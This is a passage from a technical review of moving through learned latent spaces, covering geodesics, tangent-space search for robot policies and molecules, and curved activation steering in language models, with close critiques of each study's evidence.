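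where the sums run over the nearest training embeddings c_i, z_i are their patterns, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Three neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would contribute 57%, 29% and 14%.

The lookup reproduced frames better than a trained network with two hidden layers. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 33.9 decibels against the network's 30.1 for simulated fluid flows, 35.0 against 32.1 for calcium imaging of mouse brains, and 36.8 against 34.1 for videos of facial expressions. A gain of three decibels halves the squared error.

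A lookup always returns a blend of real patterns, even for a point in an empty region. When Sandilya and colleagues moved embeddings in random directions, the quality of the face frames fell gradually, from 38.2 decibels to 35.5 at a distance of 3. Part of this gradual decline comes from the lookup itself, so it is only weak evidence that the space is smooth. The lookup also fills in whatever the encoder discarded. If the encoder ignores a picture's background, the edited picture gets its background from whichever training pictures lie nearby.

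A trained decoder can limit a traversal in another way. Long, Cartis and Fink Shustin (2025), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization*, study searches for the input with the lowest value of a function f, carried out in the latent space of a VAE. If f* is the lowest value overall and f̄* the lowest that the decoder can reach, the error of the best input found so far is

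$$f(\hat x)-f^*=\bigl[f(\hat x)-\bar f^*\bigr]+\bigl[\bar f^*-f^*\bigr].$$

More searching shrinks only the first bracket. If the decoder cannot produce the best input, only retraining the decoder can remove the remaining error, and even that may not work.

*Is Disentanglement enough?* (2021) found a similar limit in models that generate music. Methods trained with labels had similar disentanglement scores but differed considerably in how well a user could control the output. The study attributes the difference to the decoders and to holes in the latent space, regions that no training example occupies.

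### Straight lines through empty space

A ring has such a hole in the middle. Suppose an encoder places an animal's headings on a circle of radius one. The midpoint between the embeddings of 0 and 90 degrees is (0.5, 0.5), which lies 0.29 inside the circle. The midpoint between the embeddings of 0 and 180 degrees is the centre, which is equally far from every heading. A lookup there blends arbitrary headings, and a decoder gets an input unlike any it was trained on.

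Moving along the surface of the sphere instead of through it helps only if the data fill the sphere or follow one of its great circles. On the smaller ring derived earlier for κτ = 0.5, the great circle between opposite headings passes over the pole, which is 0.77 from the nearest embedding. The straight line stays slightly closer to the data, at most 0.71 from the nearest embedding.

One remedy is to fit a smooth curve γ through the embeddings of a sequence. Sandilya and colleagues minimise

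$$\sum_s\lVert\gamma(\alpha_s)-c_s\rVert^2+\lambda\int\lVert\gamma''(\alpha)\rVert^2\,d\alpha,$$

where α_s gives the order of the frames and λ penalises bending. Moving along the curve then means changing the single number α. Another remedy is to extrapolate from the most recent embeddings:

$$c(s+\Delta)\approx c(s)+\dot c(s)\,\Delta+\tfrac12\ddot c(s)\,\Delta^2.$$

The first-order version of this rule uses only the velocity ċ, while the second-order version also includes the acceleration c̈. Sandilya and colleagues applied these rules to the raw diffusion patterns, which have 4,096 numbers each, and to the contrastive embeddings, which have three or eight. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the resulting frames in decibels.

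| Rule | Space | Fluid flows | Calcium imaging | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Raw patterns | 28.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| Straight line | Contrastive | 28.3 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| First-order steps | Raw patterns | 29.3 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| First-order steps | Contrastive | 33.0 | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| Second-order steps | Raw patterns | 35.3 | 38.0 | 38.3 |
| Second-order steps | Contrastive | 35.7 | 38.6 | 39.0 |

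The contrastive embedding helped most with first-order steps, by 3.6 to 5.5 decibels, so its paths seem to be locally straighter than those of the raw patterns, though they still curve over longer stretches. It improved second-order steps by only 0.4 to 0.7 decibels. The large advantage over straight lines reported earlier, 35.7 decibels against 28.3 on fluid flows, therefore comes mostly from the curved rule, which reaches 35.3 without contrastive training.

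Fitted curves matched the second-order steps in the contrastive space, but each curve was fitted to the frames it then reproduced, so this mainly shows that the curves pass through their own data points. In a harder test, predicting short held-out segments of fluid flows, the fitted curve reached 34.5 decibels, second-order steps 34.3 and a recurrent network 34.2, with standard deviations of about 2.

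Curvature also matters in image generators. *ContraCLIP* (2022) steers a face generator using CLIP, a model trained contrastively on pairs of images and texts. Straight paths in CLIP's space produced heavy artefacts after a distance of about 11, while curved paths reached about 29 without extreme artefacts. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a single direction generally cannot cover the full range of an ordered visual concept in text-to-image models. Its method fits a curve, so the steering vector depends on the image's current position along the concept. The curve also outperformed a straight line on attributes left out of the fitting, and its advantage was largest for the concepts whose paths bend most.

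### Shortest paths under a pulled-back metric

A fitted curve needs an ordered sequence of embeddings. With a decoder g, one can define a path between any two points by measuring distance through the decoder's output. A small move dz changes the output by J dz, where J is the decoder's Jacobian matrix at z, so the squared length of the change is

$$dz^{\top}M(z)\,dz,\qquad M(z)=J(z)^{\top}J(z).$$

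M is the *pullback metric*, because it carries the notion of distance in the output back to the latent space. The length of a path γ from t = 0 to t = 1 is

$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^{\top}M(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt,$$

and the shortest path between two points is a *geodesic*. To compute one, place a chain of points between the two ends and adjust them to minimise the sum of ‖g(z_{i+1}) − g(z_i)‖² over neighbouring points. This also makes the steps equal in the output.

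The earlier encoder embeds a position u on the track, in centimetres, as the single number v = e^{u/100}, so the 160-centimetre track runs from 1 to 4.95. The point halfway between these numbers is 2.98, which decodes to 109 centimetres, although the middle of the track is at 80. The decoder is u = 100 log v, so M = (100/v)², and the length from v₁ to v₂ is 100 log(v₂/v₁), the true distance in centimetres. Measured by this length, the midpoint of the track is v = 2.23, which decodes to 80.

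The metric measures how much the decoder's output changes, not whether the output is realistic. Suppose the output changes at a constant rate along the ring. The half circle between opposite headings has length 3.14, while the straight line across the hole has length 2. The shortest path therefore follows the ring only if the output changes, on average, more than 1.57 times as fast along the straight line as along the ring. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because there is no training data in the hole. If the decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each measurement, one can add a second term to the metric, built from the Jacobian of the standard deviation. This term makes paths through the hole longer, provided that the decoder's uncertainty rises away from the data.

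For a contrastive encoder f without a decoder, the pullback can run the other way. If a separate generator G turns its own latent point w into an image, the metric

$$M(w)=\bigl(J_fJ_G\bigr)^{\top}\bigl(J_fJ_G\bigr)$$

measures how far a move in w shifts the image's contrastive embedding. Directions that the encoder ignores then have length zero. If the encoder discarded the background, the path can change the background at no cost.

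Sandilya and colleagues also tested IsoDiff, a diffusion model whose training loss favours a latent space that preserves distances. On the face videos, interpolation along straight lines reached 35.1 decibels and interpolation with second-order steps reached 42.5. These scores were the same in IsoDiff's own space and in a contrastive embedding of it. The contrastive layer did not improve interpolation when the generative model had already learned a regular geometry.

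### Steps along the local tangent space

Often the end point is unknown, and there is only a goal, such as a property the output should have. One can train a network to predict the property from the embedding and move along the gradient of its prediction, but this easily leads away from the data. Suppose a search starts on the ring at (1, 0) and the goal is to reduce half the squared distance to a target at (0, 1). The gradient is (1, −1), so a step of size 0.5 leads to (0.5, 0.5), inside the ring.

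Li and colleagues keep the search near the data by removing the part of each step that would move away from it. At the current point h_t, they do the following.

1. Find the nearest neighbours of h_t among the training embeddings.
2. Compute their main directions of variation by principal component analysis, and collect the top p as columns of a matrix V_t.
3. Form the projection P_t = V_t V_tᵀ, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along these directions.
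4. Take the step

$$h_{t+1}=h_t-\eta\,P_t\,\nabla_h\mathcal{L}(h_t).$$

The chosen directions approximate the *tangent space*, the flat surface that touches the data manifold at that point. On the ring, the tangent at (1, 0) is vertical, so the projected gradient is (0, −1). A step of size 0.1 against this gradient leads to (1, 0.1), which is 0.005 outside the ring, while the unprojected step ends 0.094 inside it.

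Projecting each step onto the tangent does not return the point to the ring, so small errors accumulate. Sixteen tangent steps of length 0.1 take the point about a quarter of the way round and leave it 0.08 outside the ring. A search can also get stuck if the target is directly opposite, because the gradient then points through the centre and its tangent part is zero. A geodesic between the two headings would avoid this problem, but computing it requires a decoder and a known end point.

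### Steering a simulated robot

Li and colleagues applied this procedure to robot policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on the robot's current state. Their study is the most direct test of whether a contrastive loss makes a space easier to move through. The robot, HalfCheetah, is a simulated runner with six motors and two rewards, one for forward speed and one for using little energy. A policy's *return* on each reward is the total it earns over a run. To get varied behaviour, the researchers trained agents on different weightings of the two rewards and also kept partly trained versions. This gave roughly 500 policies, with 8,000 steps of recorded behaviour from each.

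Their model combines generative and contrastive training.

1. The encoder takes 32 pairs of states and actions from one policy and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a 32-dimensional embedding h, as in a VAE.
2. The decoder receives h and the robot's current state, and learns to choose the action that the original policy chose.
3. For each reward, a linear map U projects h to four dimensions, where the Rank-N-Contrast loss orders the policies by their returns.
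4. A penalty, ‖UUᵀ − I‖², keeps the rows of U perpendicular and of length one. The map then does not stretch distances, and the order carries over to the corresponding directions of h.
5. With the encoder and the maps frozen, a small network learns to predict each return from the projected embedding.

When Li and colleagues ran the decoded policies in the simulator, their returns were mostly within 10% of the originals.

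To find a new policy, the user sets a target for the forward return and a lower limit for the energy return. In one example, the search started from a policy with a forward return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000. The task was a forward return of 6,000 with an energy return of at least −3,000. If ℓ(h) is the squared difference between the predicted forward return and its target, and c(h) is the limit minus the predicted energy return, the limit holds when c(h) ≤ 0. The search follows the projected gradient of

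$$\mathcal{L}(h,\lambda)=\ell(h)+\lambda\,c(h),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta_\lambda\,c(h_{t+1})\bigr).$$

The paper puts a minus sign before λ, which would reward breaking the limit under its definition of c. While the policy uses too much energy, λ grows and pushes the search towards policies that use less. In the example, the search first moved into the permitted region and then along its edge to the target.

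Li and colleagues repeated this on 100 tasks with random starting points, targets and limits, comparing the full model with three reduced ones. The last two columns come from running the resulting policies in the simulator.

| Training | Successful searches | Deviation from the forward target | Violation of the energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE and Rank-N-Contrast | 98% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| VAE alone | 11% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
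| VAE and InfoNCE | 55% | 25.5% | 8.9% |
| Rank-N-Contrast, autoencoder without the variational part | 62% | 12.4% | 3.6% |

The gap between 98% and the other rows is far larger than chance would produce in 100 tasks, though 55% and 62% are too close to tell apart. InfoNCE helped a good deal, but it groups samples of the same policy without ordering policies by return. Removing the variational part hardly changed the accuracy of the final policies and mainly made the search fail more often, probably because the prior term fills gaps between embeddings.

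The 98% success rate counts searches that reached a solution meeting the requirements according to the model's own predictors. The simulator runs measure real behaviour instead, and they support the ranking. In those runs, the policies stayed within the energy limit almost perfectly but missed the forward target by 11.7% on average. Imperfect decoding may account for much of this miss, since the decoder alone caused differences of up to about 10%.

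The 11% for the plain VAE may make its space look harder to move through than it is. Only the contrastive loss connects the projections U to returns, because training the predictors doesn't change U. If this baseline otherwise kept the same design, its predictors received four directions of h chosen without regard to returns. Its searches could then have failed because the predictors were poor, even if the 32-dimensional space was easy to move through. A fairer baseline would give the predictors all of h.

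Li and colleagues compared projected with ordinary gradient steps on one task. With ordinary steps, predicted returns drifted away from the returns the decoded policies earned, which suggests that the search had reached a region where both the predictors and the decoder were unreliable. Projected steps kept predicted and earned returns closer together. The evidence is a single pair of curves. The researchers also trained policy spaces for simulated walkers, hoppers, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, but report searches only for HalfCheetah.

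### Searching for molecules

A second with-and-without comparison, on molecules, shows a much smaller benefit. In *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation with Variational Autoencoders and Deep Metric Learning*, Grosnit, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) search the latent space of a VAE with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the points tested so far and uses it to choose the next one. Their main goal was a molecule with a high penalised logP, a score based on how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily solvent, than in water.

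Their triplet loss takes an anchor, a positive whose score differs from the anchor's by less than a threshold, and a negative whose score differs by more. With d₊ and d₋ for the anchor's latent distances to the positive and the negative, the loss is proportional to

$$w_+w_-\log\bigl(1+e^{d_+-d_-}\bigr).$$

The weight w₊ grows as the positive's score gets closer to the anchor's, and w₋ grows as the negative's score gets further from it. The baseline also uses the scores, by retraining the VAE with more weight on high-scoring molecules. It has no loss on pairs, so the comparison isolates the effect of arranging the space.

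With 1% of the labels available at the start, the search with the triplet loss needed 2,437 evaluations on average to match the previous best score, 11.5% fewer than the baseline's 2,753. A VAE that also learned to predict the score needed 2,596. Results depended on the form of the loss. A contrastive loss on pairs improved two other tasks, fitting a mechanical shape and reconstructing a mathematical expression, but did worse on molecules. A simple loss that compares latent distances with score differences reached only about 86% of the target score before the evaluation budget ran out.

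The gain may be smaller than for the robot because Bayesian optimisation can cope with an uneven landscape, while the robot search has to follow a gradient. The baseline was also trained with the scores, unlike the plain VAE for robot policies.

Some molecular properties can be steered without a contrastive loss. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, trained a VAE on nearly 800,000 molecules written as text strings, with only reconstruction and prior terms in the loss. They then froze the model and fitted a linear regression from the latent vector z to each chemical property. Moving z by ε times the regression weights w raises the predicted property by ε‖w‖².

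The latent space strongly encodes the length of the string and the number of symbols for branches and rings, so a predicted property can rise because these features change, even if the property itself does not. Longer strings, for example, usually describe larger molecules. Elabid and colleagues therefore removed the part of each property that these features explain and checked whether the latent vector still predicted the rest. They then decoded the molecules along each path and computed their actual properties. Six properties changed steadily in the intended direction, including size, polar surface area and preference for oil over water. Others had no good global direction, and a local gradient, which depends on the starting molecule, described them better. Some properties therefore don't need a contrastive loss, but the study has no contrastive version, so it is unclear whether such a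 loss would help with the rest.

### Images with and without a contrastive term

*CoDeGAN* (2021) uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator's input has one part for the class and another for everything else. The class part controlled which kind of image appeared when a contrastive term was used, but had no such effect on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing without that term. The evidence is sample images, with no measured score.

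Sandilya and colleagues compared their contrastive embedding with a β-VAE and with principal components of the same size, using test segments of video.

| Videos | Principal components | β-VAE | Contrastive embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flows | 31.8 dB | 32.2 dB | 33.9 dB |
| Calcium imaging | 34.7 dB | 34.6 dB | 35.7 dB |
| Faces | 34.8 dB | 35.8 dB | 36.3 dB |

The contrastive embedding scored 0.5 to 1.7 decibels higher than the β-VAE, but each method used its own decoder. Replacing the contrastive embedding's lookup decoder with a trained network lowered its score by 2.7 to 3.8 decibels, so the choice of decoder could account for the whole difference between the methods.

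### Control without readability, and the reverse

Moving along a path can change the output as intended even if nobody can tell what the coordinates represent, so readability has to be measured separately. For the robot policies, Li and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the embedding to the returns of policies that the encoder had not seen. The squared error was 0.20 with the full model and 0.85 with the VAE alone. Because the returns have a variance of about 1, the regression explains roughly 80% of the variance with the full model and 15% with the VAE alone. Readability and control improved together here, as one would expect when the loss orders the space by the same quantity that the search uses.

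In the molecule study, Grosnit and colleagues measured how well a statistical model predicted scores from latent position, using the log-likelihood of held-out points (higher is better). The log-ratio loss requires ratios of latent distances to match ratios of score differences.

| Added loss | Shapes | Expressions | Molecules | Search with all labels available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.87 | −2.99 | −1.79 | Baseline |
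| Contrastive | −1.75 | −1.39 | −1.75 | Better on shapes and expressions, worse on molecules |
| Log-ratio | −1.05 | −3.26 | −2.12 | Among the best on all three |
| Triplet | −2.03 | −1.91 | −1.55 | Among the best on all three |

With the log-ratio loss, the scores of expressions and molecules were no easier to predict than without an added loss, yet the search was among the best on both. The contrastive loss made expression scores by far the easiest to predict but did not give the best search. The differences on molecules were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

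*DualContrast* (2024) describes a case where a code scored well on being separate from content but gave no control over the generated image. Its VAE has one code for an image's content and another for transformations such as rotation. Without contrastive losses, both codes predicted a digit's class equally well. With a contrastive loss on the transformation code alone, that code no longer predicted the class, as intended, but it had become uninformative about everything, and changing it had no effect on the image. The model needed a contrastive loss on both codes.

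Sandilya and colleagues also checked whether their embedding separates time from the Reynolds number, which determines whether a fluid flow is steady. They fitted a linear regression to predict each. The cosine between the two sets of weights was 0.10 (84 degrees) for the raw patterns and 0.02 (89 degrees) for the contrastive embedding, so moving along the time direction would change the predicted Reynolds number very little in either space.

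Their easiest path to interpret concerns patients treated for depression with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic coil is held against the head. Sandilya and colleagues simulated the electric field the coil produces in each patient's brain. They counted patients as responders if their score on a depression scale fell by at least half. In the contrastive embedding, they located where the fields of each group, responders and non-responders, were most concentrated. They then moved between the two places in five steps and decoded the embedding at each step. The resulting images show which parts of the cortex would receive a stronger or weaker field.

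However, the embedding separates the two groups poorly. The best classifier trained on it was 66% accurate, compared with 57% for the raw patterns. Predicting "non-responder" for all 110 patients would be 73% accurate, because 80 of them were non-responders. The study also did not test whether changing a patient's field along this path would improve the treatment.

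## Curved paths inside language models trained without such a loss

In the robot-policy experiment, a contrastive loss had ordered the representation space before anyone searched it. Language models are a useful comparison because they are trained only to predict the next token, with no loss that pulls chosen pairs of samples together. Some concepts still lie on rings and curves in their internal activations. If following such a curve gives better control over the model than following a straight line, useful curved geometry can arise without contrastive training.

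An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer of the model passes on for each token, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. *Steering* means changing these numbers while the model runs, so that the remaining layers use the changed values. The usual method, as for generative models, is to add a multiple of the difference between the average activations for examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. This moves the activation along a straight line.

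*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) applied this method to 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the vector separated the two kinds of example well. Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

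### How predicting text can produce a ring

A language model's score for a next token y, f(x)·g(y), approximates log p(y|x) up to a term that depends only on the preceding text x. Suppose the correct weekday has a score of 0, and days one, two and three steps away have scores of −4, −5 and −6. Each correct answer then has a list of seven scores. The lists for neighbouring days are a distance of 6.0 apart, those for days two steps apart 7.7, and those for days three steps apart 9.1, so the seven lists form a closed loop. Because the scores are linear in f(x), the part of f(x) that affects them has the same layout, up to linear stretching.

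The training text thus plays the same role as CEBRA's pairing rule, because it determines which answers go with which contexts. This argument covers only the last layer. For earlier layers, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites research that attributes the ring of weekdays to the statistics of the training text.

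### Curves through average activations

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar ones about months, letters and ages, and fitted a curve for each task.

1. Record the activation at the last token in layer 28, which has about three layers after it.
2. Reduce the 4,096 numbers to 64 by principal component analysis.
3. Average all activations that share a correct answer, such as Wednesday.
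4. Fit a spline, a smooth curve that passes through every average. For weekdays and months, the curve closes on itself.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, the probabilities of the possible answers plus one entry for all other tokens. They measured the distance between two outputs p and q with the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖/√2. The table shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

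| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight-line distances understate long gaps along a curve. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, a three-day gap is three times as long as a one-day gap when measured along the arc, but only 2.2 times as long when measured in a straight line.

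The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they seem. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order of the answers for both curves, and distance along any curve grows with the number of steps. If the step lengths of two curves through 91 ages varied randomly and independently between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average, distances along the two curves would still typically correlate at about 0.99. For weekdays and months, the researchers ordered the activation curve by the angle of each average in the first two principal components, so the ring there does not depend on a supplied order.

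### Replacing activations along a path

To test whether the curve affects behaviour, Wurgaft and colleagues chose pairs of answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, and placed 50 points along a curved or straight path between their average activations. They substituted each point for the activation in 16 prompts, ran the remaining layers and averaged the outputs. Along the curve, probability moved in order from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any single day.

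The invented weekday scores illustrate a possible reason for this. If the layers after the change were linear, each score halfway from Monday to Thursday would be the average of its values at the two ends. At that midpoint, Monday and Thursday would each have a probability of 35%, and Tuesday and Wednesday 8% each. Neither Tuesday nor Wednesday would be the most likely answer anywhere on the line.

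The researchers scored each path by measuring the distance from each of its 50 outputs to the nearest point on the output curve, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), and adding up the distances. This distance is zero for identical distributions. An output with its probability split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from one with all its probability on Monday.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The last two columns show how closely (R²) the path they found and the straight line follow the activation curve.

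| Task | Distance from natural outputs, curve | Straight line | R² of the path found from outputs | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curve's outputs were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones than the straight line's. Some of this advantage may come from disturbing less of the prompt's activation, because the researchers replaced only the 64 principal components on the curve but all 4,096 numbers on the straight line. The reverse test avoids this problem by comparing both paths within the same 64 dimensions, and it still favours the curve. The fit is only moderate for ages.

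### Geometry learned within a prompt

A model can form a layout for relations that exist only in its prompt, as well as for familiar ones such as those between weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. To predict the next word, the model has to learn which words are neighbours. Its activations formed a curved sheet. Distances along the sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row and left the column almost unchanged.

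The sheet bulges because the walk visits inner squares more often than outer ones. Uneven coverage distorts CEBRA's embeddings for a similar reason.

Another test used a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley. Distances between outputs correlated at 0.99 with distances along the curve of car positions in the network's activations, but at only 0.06 with straight-line distances, because the curve nearly closes and brings distant positions together. The outputs were probabilities that the researchers computed from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so some of the agreement follows from how the outputs were computed. The decoded frames are better evidence, because the car moved smoothly up the hill along the curve but was blurred or in an ambiguous place halfway along the straight line.

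In all these experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues used labels only after training, to sort activations by answer and fit the curve. The experiments support following a curve where one exists, but they can't show whether a contrastive loss would make such curves smoother or easier to find, because none of the networks was trained with one. They avoid the circularity that makes CEBRA's rings hard to interpret, since no pairing rule arranged the weekdays in a loop. Every task has a known one-token answer, and the researchers leave concepts such as refusal or flattery to future work.

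### Learning the curve from the outputs

The spline needs a label for each prompt and a decision about whether the curve closes. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, avoid both by training an encoder φ on pairs of activations, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left[\bigl(\lVert\varphi(h_i)-\varphi(h_j)\rVert-d_{ij}\bigr)^2e^{-0.1\,d_{ij}}\right],$$

where d_ij is the Hellinger distance between the outputs for prompts i and j. Further terms make the embedding reproduce the activation and the output probabilities. The encoder learns from pairs, as a contrastive encoder does, but it matches distances and has no positives or negatives. The user still has to list the relevant tokens, such as the seven weekdays. The steering path is the shortest one under the encoder's pullback metric, which measures a step by how far it moves the embedding.

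Oozeer and colleagues compared this path with a straight line and a labelled spline on the same four tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the table, a lower distance means more natural outputs. The last two columns give the share of in-between answers that were the model's top choice at some point along the path. On the way from Monday to Thursday, for example, the in-between answers are Tuesday and Wednesday.

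| Task | Distance, straight line | Labelled spline | Learned path | In-between answers, spline | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 37% | 63% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 82% | 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 59% | 28% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 95% | 14% |

The learned path was more natural than both baselines for weekdays and months, and less natural for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that on the larger tasks the baselines score well because they barely move the model. That explanation doesn't fit the ages task, where the spline passed through 95% of the ages in between. The learned path skipped most of them, much like the straight lines in Wurgaft and colleagues' tests.

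The comparison was also unequal in the opposite direction, because the baselines replaced 64 components and the learned method replaced the whole activation. This matters most for the claim that the learned method steers more strongly. At the end of the path, it gave the target weekday a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the baselines, and the target age 0.78, compared with 0.14. But every path ends at the average activation for the target answer, so this difference comes from how much of the activation each method replaces, not from the route.

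Oozeer and colleagues trained 15 variants of the encoder on the 64 components instead. None steered better than the straight line on weekdays, and none of the seven they also tested on months beat it there. They did not test a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, but they name this control as a next step.

They checked the encoder against the exact metric for weekdays, which they computed by differentiating through the model's last layers. The paths found with the two methods differed on average by 0.2% of the distance between their ends. They read this as evidence that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact calculation, which takes about three minutes per pair, compared with thirty seconds for the encoder. However, both searches started from the straight line in the full space, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

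In this study the labelled spline was hardly different from the straight line. This weakens the case for Wurgaft and colleagues' 2.8-fold advantage but doesn't refute it, because replacing 64 components moved the model much less here. On weekdays, only about 4% of the points on either baseline path made a weekday the most likely answer. The two studies used different model versions and prompt sets, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

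### Curveball steering

Weekdays have an obvious order, but traits such as rudeness don't, so there is no sequence of averages to fit a curve through. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation among products of activation values. If one of the new coordinates is a², where a is an activation value, adding 1 to that coordinate moves a from 1 to 1.41, but from 3 to only 3.16. A constant step in the new space therefore varies in size, and often in direction, in the original space.

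The method computes the average of each class in the new space and uses the difference between these averages as the steering direction. As the model generates text, the method maps the current activation into the new space, moves it along this direction and maps it back approximately. It then adds back the part of the activation that the mapping lost.

Raval and colleagues created artificial data by placing two classes on patches of a sphere, and they varied the sphere's radius. The straight and curved methods performed similarly when the sphere was nearly flat. On strongly curved spheres, the curved method stayed about three times closer to the data.

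To see whether real activations are curved, they trained variational autoencoders on them and, for pairs of points, divided the shortest distance under the decoder's metric by the straight-line distance in the latent space. The ratios were often well above 1, which they take as evidence against a flat space. But the ratio also depends on scale. A linear decoder that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3 for every pair, even though the space is flat. Ratios that vary between pairs aren't conclusive either, because a linear decoder can stretch some directions more than others.

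The steering tests used two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, the score is how many percentage points steering added to the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour in a two-option question. For four traits, it is how much steering raised the score out of 100 that another language model gave the text. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction.

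| Behaviour or trait | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

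Curveball did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. On Llama, it did much worse for humour and rudeness. On Phi, linear steering hardly affected the two-option questions but changed the four traits by 61 to 90 points. Linear steering can clearly work on this model, so its poor results on the questions may come partly from the choice of layer or strength. If so, Curveball's 93-point gain for corrigibility looks more impressive than it is.

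Raval and colleagues suggest a way to check when to use Curveball. They correlated the size of its step from each activation with the distance to that activation's counterpart in the other class. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where Curveball did better on both models. It was −0.42 for corrigibility and between 0 and 0.14 for the four traits. These correlations fit the Llama results except for sadness, but eight concepts are too few to establish a rule.

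Here too, class labels enter only after the language model's training, and the method has no contrastive loss.

### Contrastive encoders trained on activations

Several groups have trained contrastive encoders on a language model's activations and used them for steering, but with only two classes. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) combines an autoencoder with contrastive learning on truthful and untruthful samples, then edits activations along a direction in the resulting truthfulness space. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (2024) describes a similar procedure, in which the direction runs from the average untruthful representation to the average truthful one. *Content-free Logical Modification of Large Language Model* separates logically valid from invalid samples. Moving representations into the valid region considerably reduced logical errors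 in the model's answers.

Two classes provide no order for a curve to follow. Under the supervised contrastive loss described earlier, they would collapse towards two opposite points on the sphere, and the obvious path between those points is a straight line. These studies show that label-based contrastive training can be used for steering, but they don't test whether it produces better curved paths.

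*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses time as the auxiliary variable. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 20 out of 16,000. The method adds a contrastive loss to a fifth of the features. The anchor is a token's values on these features, the positive is the previous token's values, and the negatives come from other sequences in the batch. The contrastive loss doesn't constrain the remaining features, which can encode whatever changes from word to word.

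On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers identified a text's subject more accurately from these features than from those of two other sparse autoencoders, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. The preference for slow factors seen in recordings helps here, because the subject of a text changes more slowly than its grammar. The main experiments test how well people can interpret the features, not how well they can steer the model with them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions the premise, since features for concepts often activate at scattered positions in a text. It proposes training on the average activation of a whole passage instead.

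Labels can also guide a generative model of activations. *UniSteer* (2026) trains one on activations paired with short descriptions such as "Be [trait]", without a contrastive encoder.

No published study seems to have trained a contrastive encoder on a language model's activations with an ordered label, such as age or weekday, and compared steering in the encoder's space with steering along a spline through the raw activations. A fair test would have to replace the same number of dimensions in both cases. Neither of the two spline comparisons did this for all its methods.
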